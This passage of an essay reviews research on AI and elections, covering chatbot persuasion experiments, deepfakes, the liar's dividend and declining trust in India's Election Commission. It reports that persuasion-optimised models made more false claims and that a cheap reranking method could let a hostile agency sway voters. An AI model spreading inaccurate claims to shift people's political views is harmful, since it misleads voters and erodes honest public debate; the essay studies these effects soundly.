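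Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied 76,977 British adults, who discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In the last of three experiments, the commercial models shifted opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, in conversations that typically lasted about nine minutes. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

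This kind of persuasion doesn't have to be expensive. The researchers took a small open model and added a second model that picked the most promising of several draft replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, the same as that of a much larger commercial model. A small party or a hostile agency could use the same method.

The way the models persuaded people fits Narayanan's account less well. He worries about fake voices and large amounts of false content, but conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. The most persuasive models gave many facts or apparent facts. Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

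When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to argue from information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A campaign that only wants to win arguments could therefore spread many false claims without intending to lie.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, December 2025) tested whether talking to a chatbot changed voters' support for real candidates. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, summarise the American part, in which more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was larger, around 10 points.

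Most people who warm slightly to a candidate still vote for the other one, so a shift of 3.9 points on a 100-point preference scale does not equal 3.9% of the vote. Nature Asia (2025) also points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Participants in both studies had agreed to take part, but a real campaign has to find people willing to argue about politics with a machine, which Hackenburg and colleagues call a critical bottleneck.

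The models may have improved since. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports its main result in its title. But even a more persuasive model can only persuade people who pay attention to it. Simon and Altay cite an American trial in which 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

### Did it change a result?

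Nobody has shown that AI changed the outcome of a national election in 2024. Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed many voters, there would be traces, such as gaps between polls and results. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtle ones.

India did have such a gap. Exit polls pointed to a comfortable majority for Modi's party, which then won only 240 of 543 seats. Analysts usually blame unemployment, prices and fears about caste quotas, which seems sufficient. But such a gap can have many causes, so it is a weaker test of AI's influence than Simon and Altay suggest, and the absence of a gap elsewhere is less reassuring.

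### Has trust fallen?

Loss of trust is central to Narayanan's argument, and it is the part with the least evidence. Simon and Altay describe a small German experiment in which people who saw deepfakes then found all kinds of media less credible, even after learning the videos were fake. This is the effect Narayanan predicted, at least for a short time in a laboratory.

A meta-analysis they also cite, with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, found that people are good at spotting false news but tend to be too sceptical of true news. This weakens the fear that voters will believe anything. It does less to ease concern about truth decay, because people who already doubt too much do not need many deepfakes to justify doubting more.

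Politicians can use the same excuse. Once everyone knows that fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. India had a likely case months before Narayanan's first column. In April 2023 Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then finance minister of Tamil Nadu, said that leaked recordings in which he seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption were fabricated. The news site Rest of World asked experts to examine two clips, and they judged the second authentic.

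How well the tactic works is uncertain. In experiments with American adults, Kaylyn Schiff and colleagues found that politicians gained support by calling a written report of a scandal fake, but not by calling a video of one fake. That difference may not last if people come to doubt video as much as text.

AI can also raise trust. In August 2024 Mitchell Linegar and colleagues gave American voters AI-written articles that warned about common election myths. The articles reduced belief in the myths for at least a week and raised confidence in elections. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) have since tested the same approach with chatbot conversations.

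The best defense of Narayanan's view is that trust erodes slowly. Seeing a few fakes in each campaign might not have changed how someone voted in 2024, but it could still make them trust official results a little less each time. The low counts of viral deepfakes don't contradict this, because people can lose faith in recordings just from hearing about fakes.

Some Indian figures show the kind of decline in trust he feared. Lokniti-CSDS, a Delhi research programme that runs large election surveys, found that the share of voters with a great deal of trust in the Election Commission fell from 51% in 2019 to 28% just before the 2024 vote. But most of those five years came before ChatGPT, and throughout the period the opposition attacked the voting machines and the way the government appoints election commissioners. To separate AI's effect from causes like these, researchers would have to follow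 the same voters through several elections and record what those voters saw, but India has held only one general election since ChatGPT appeared.
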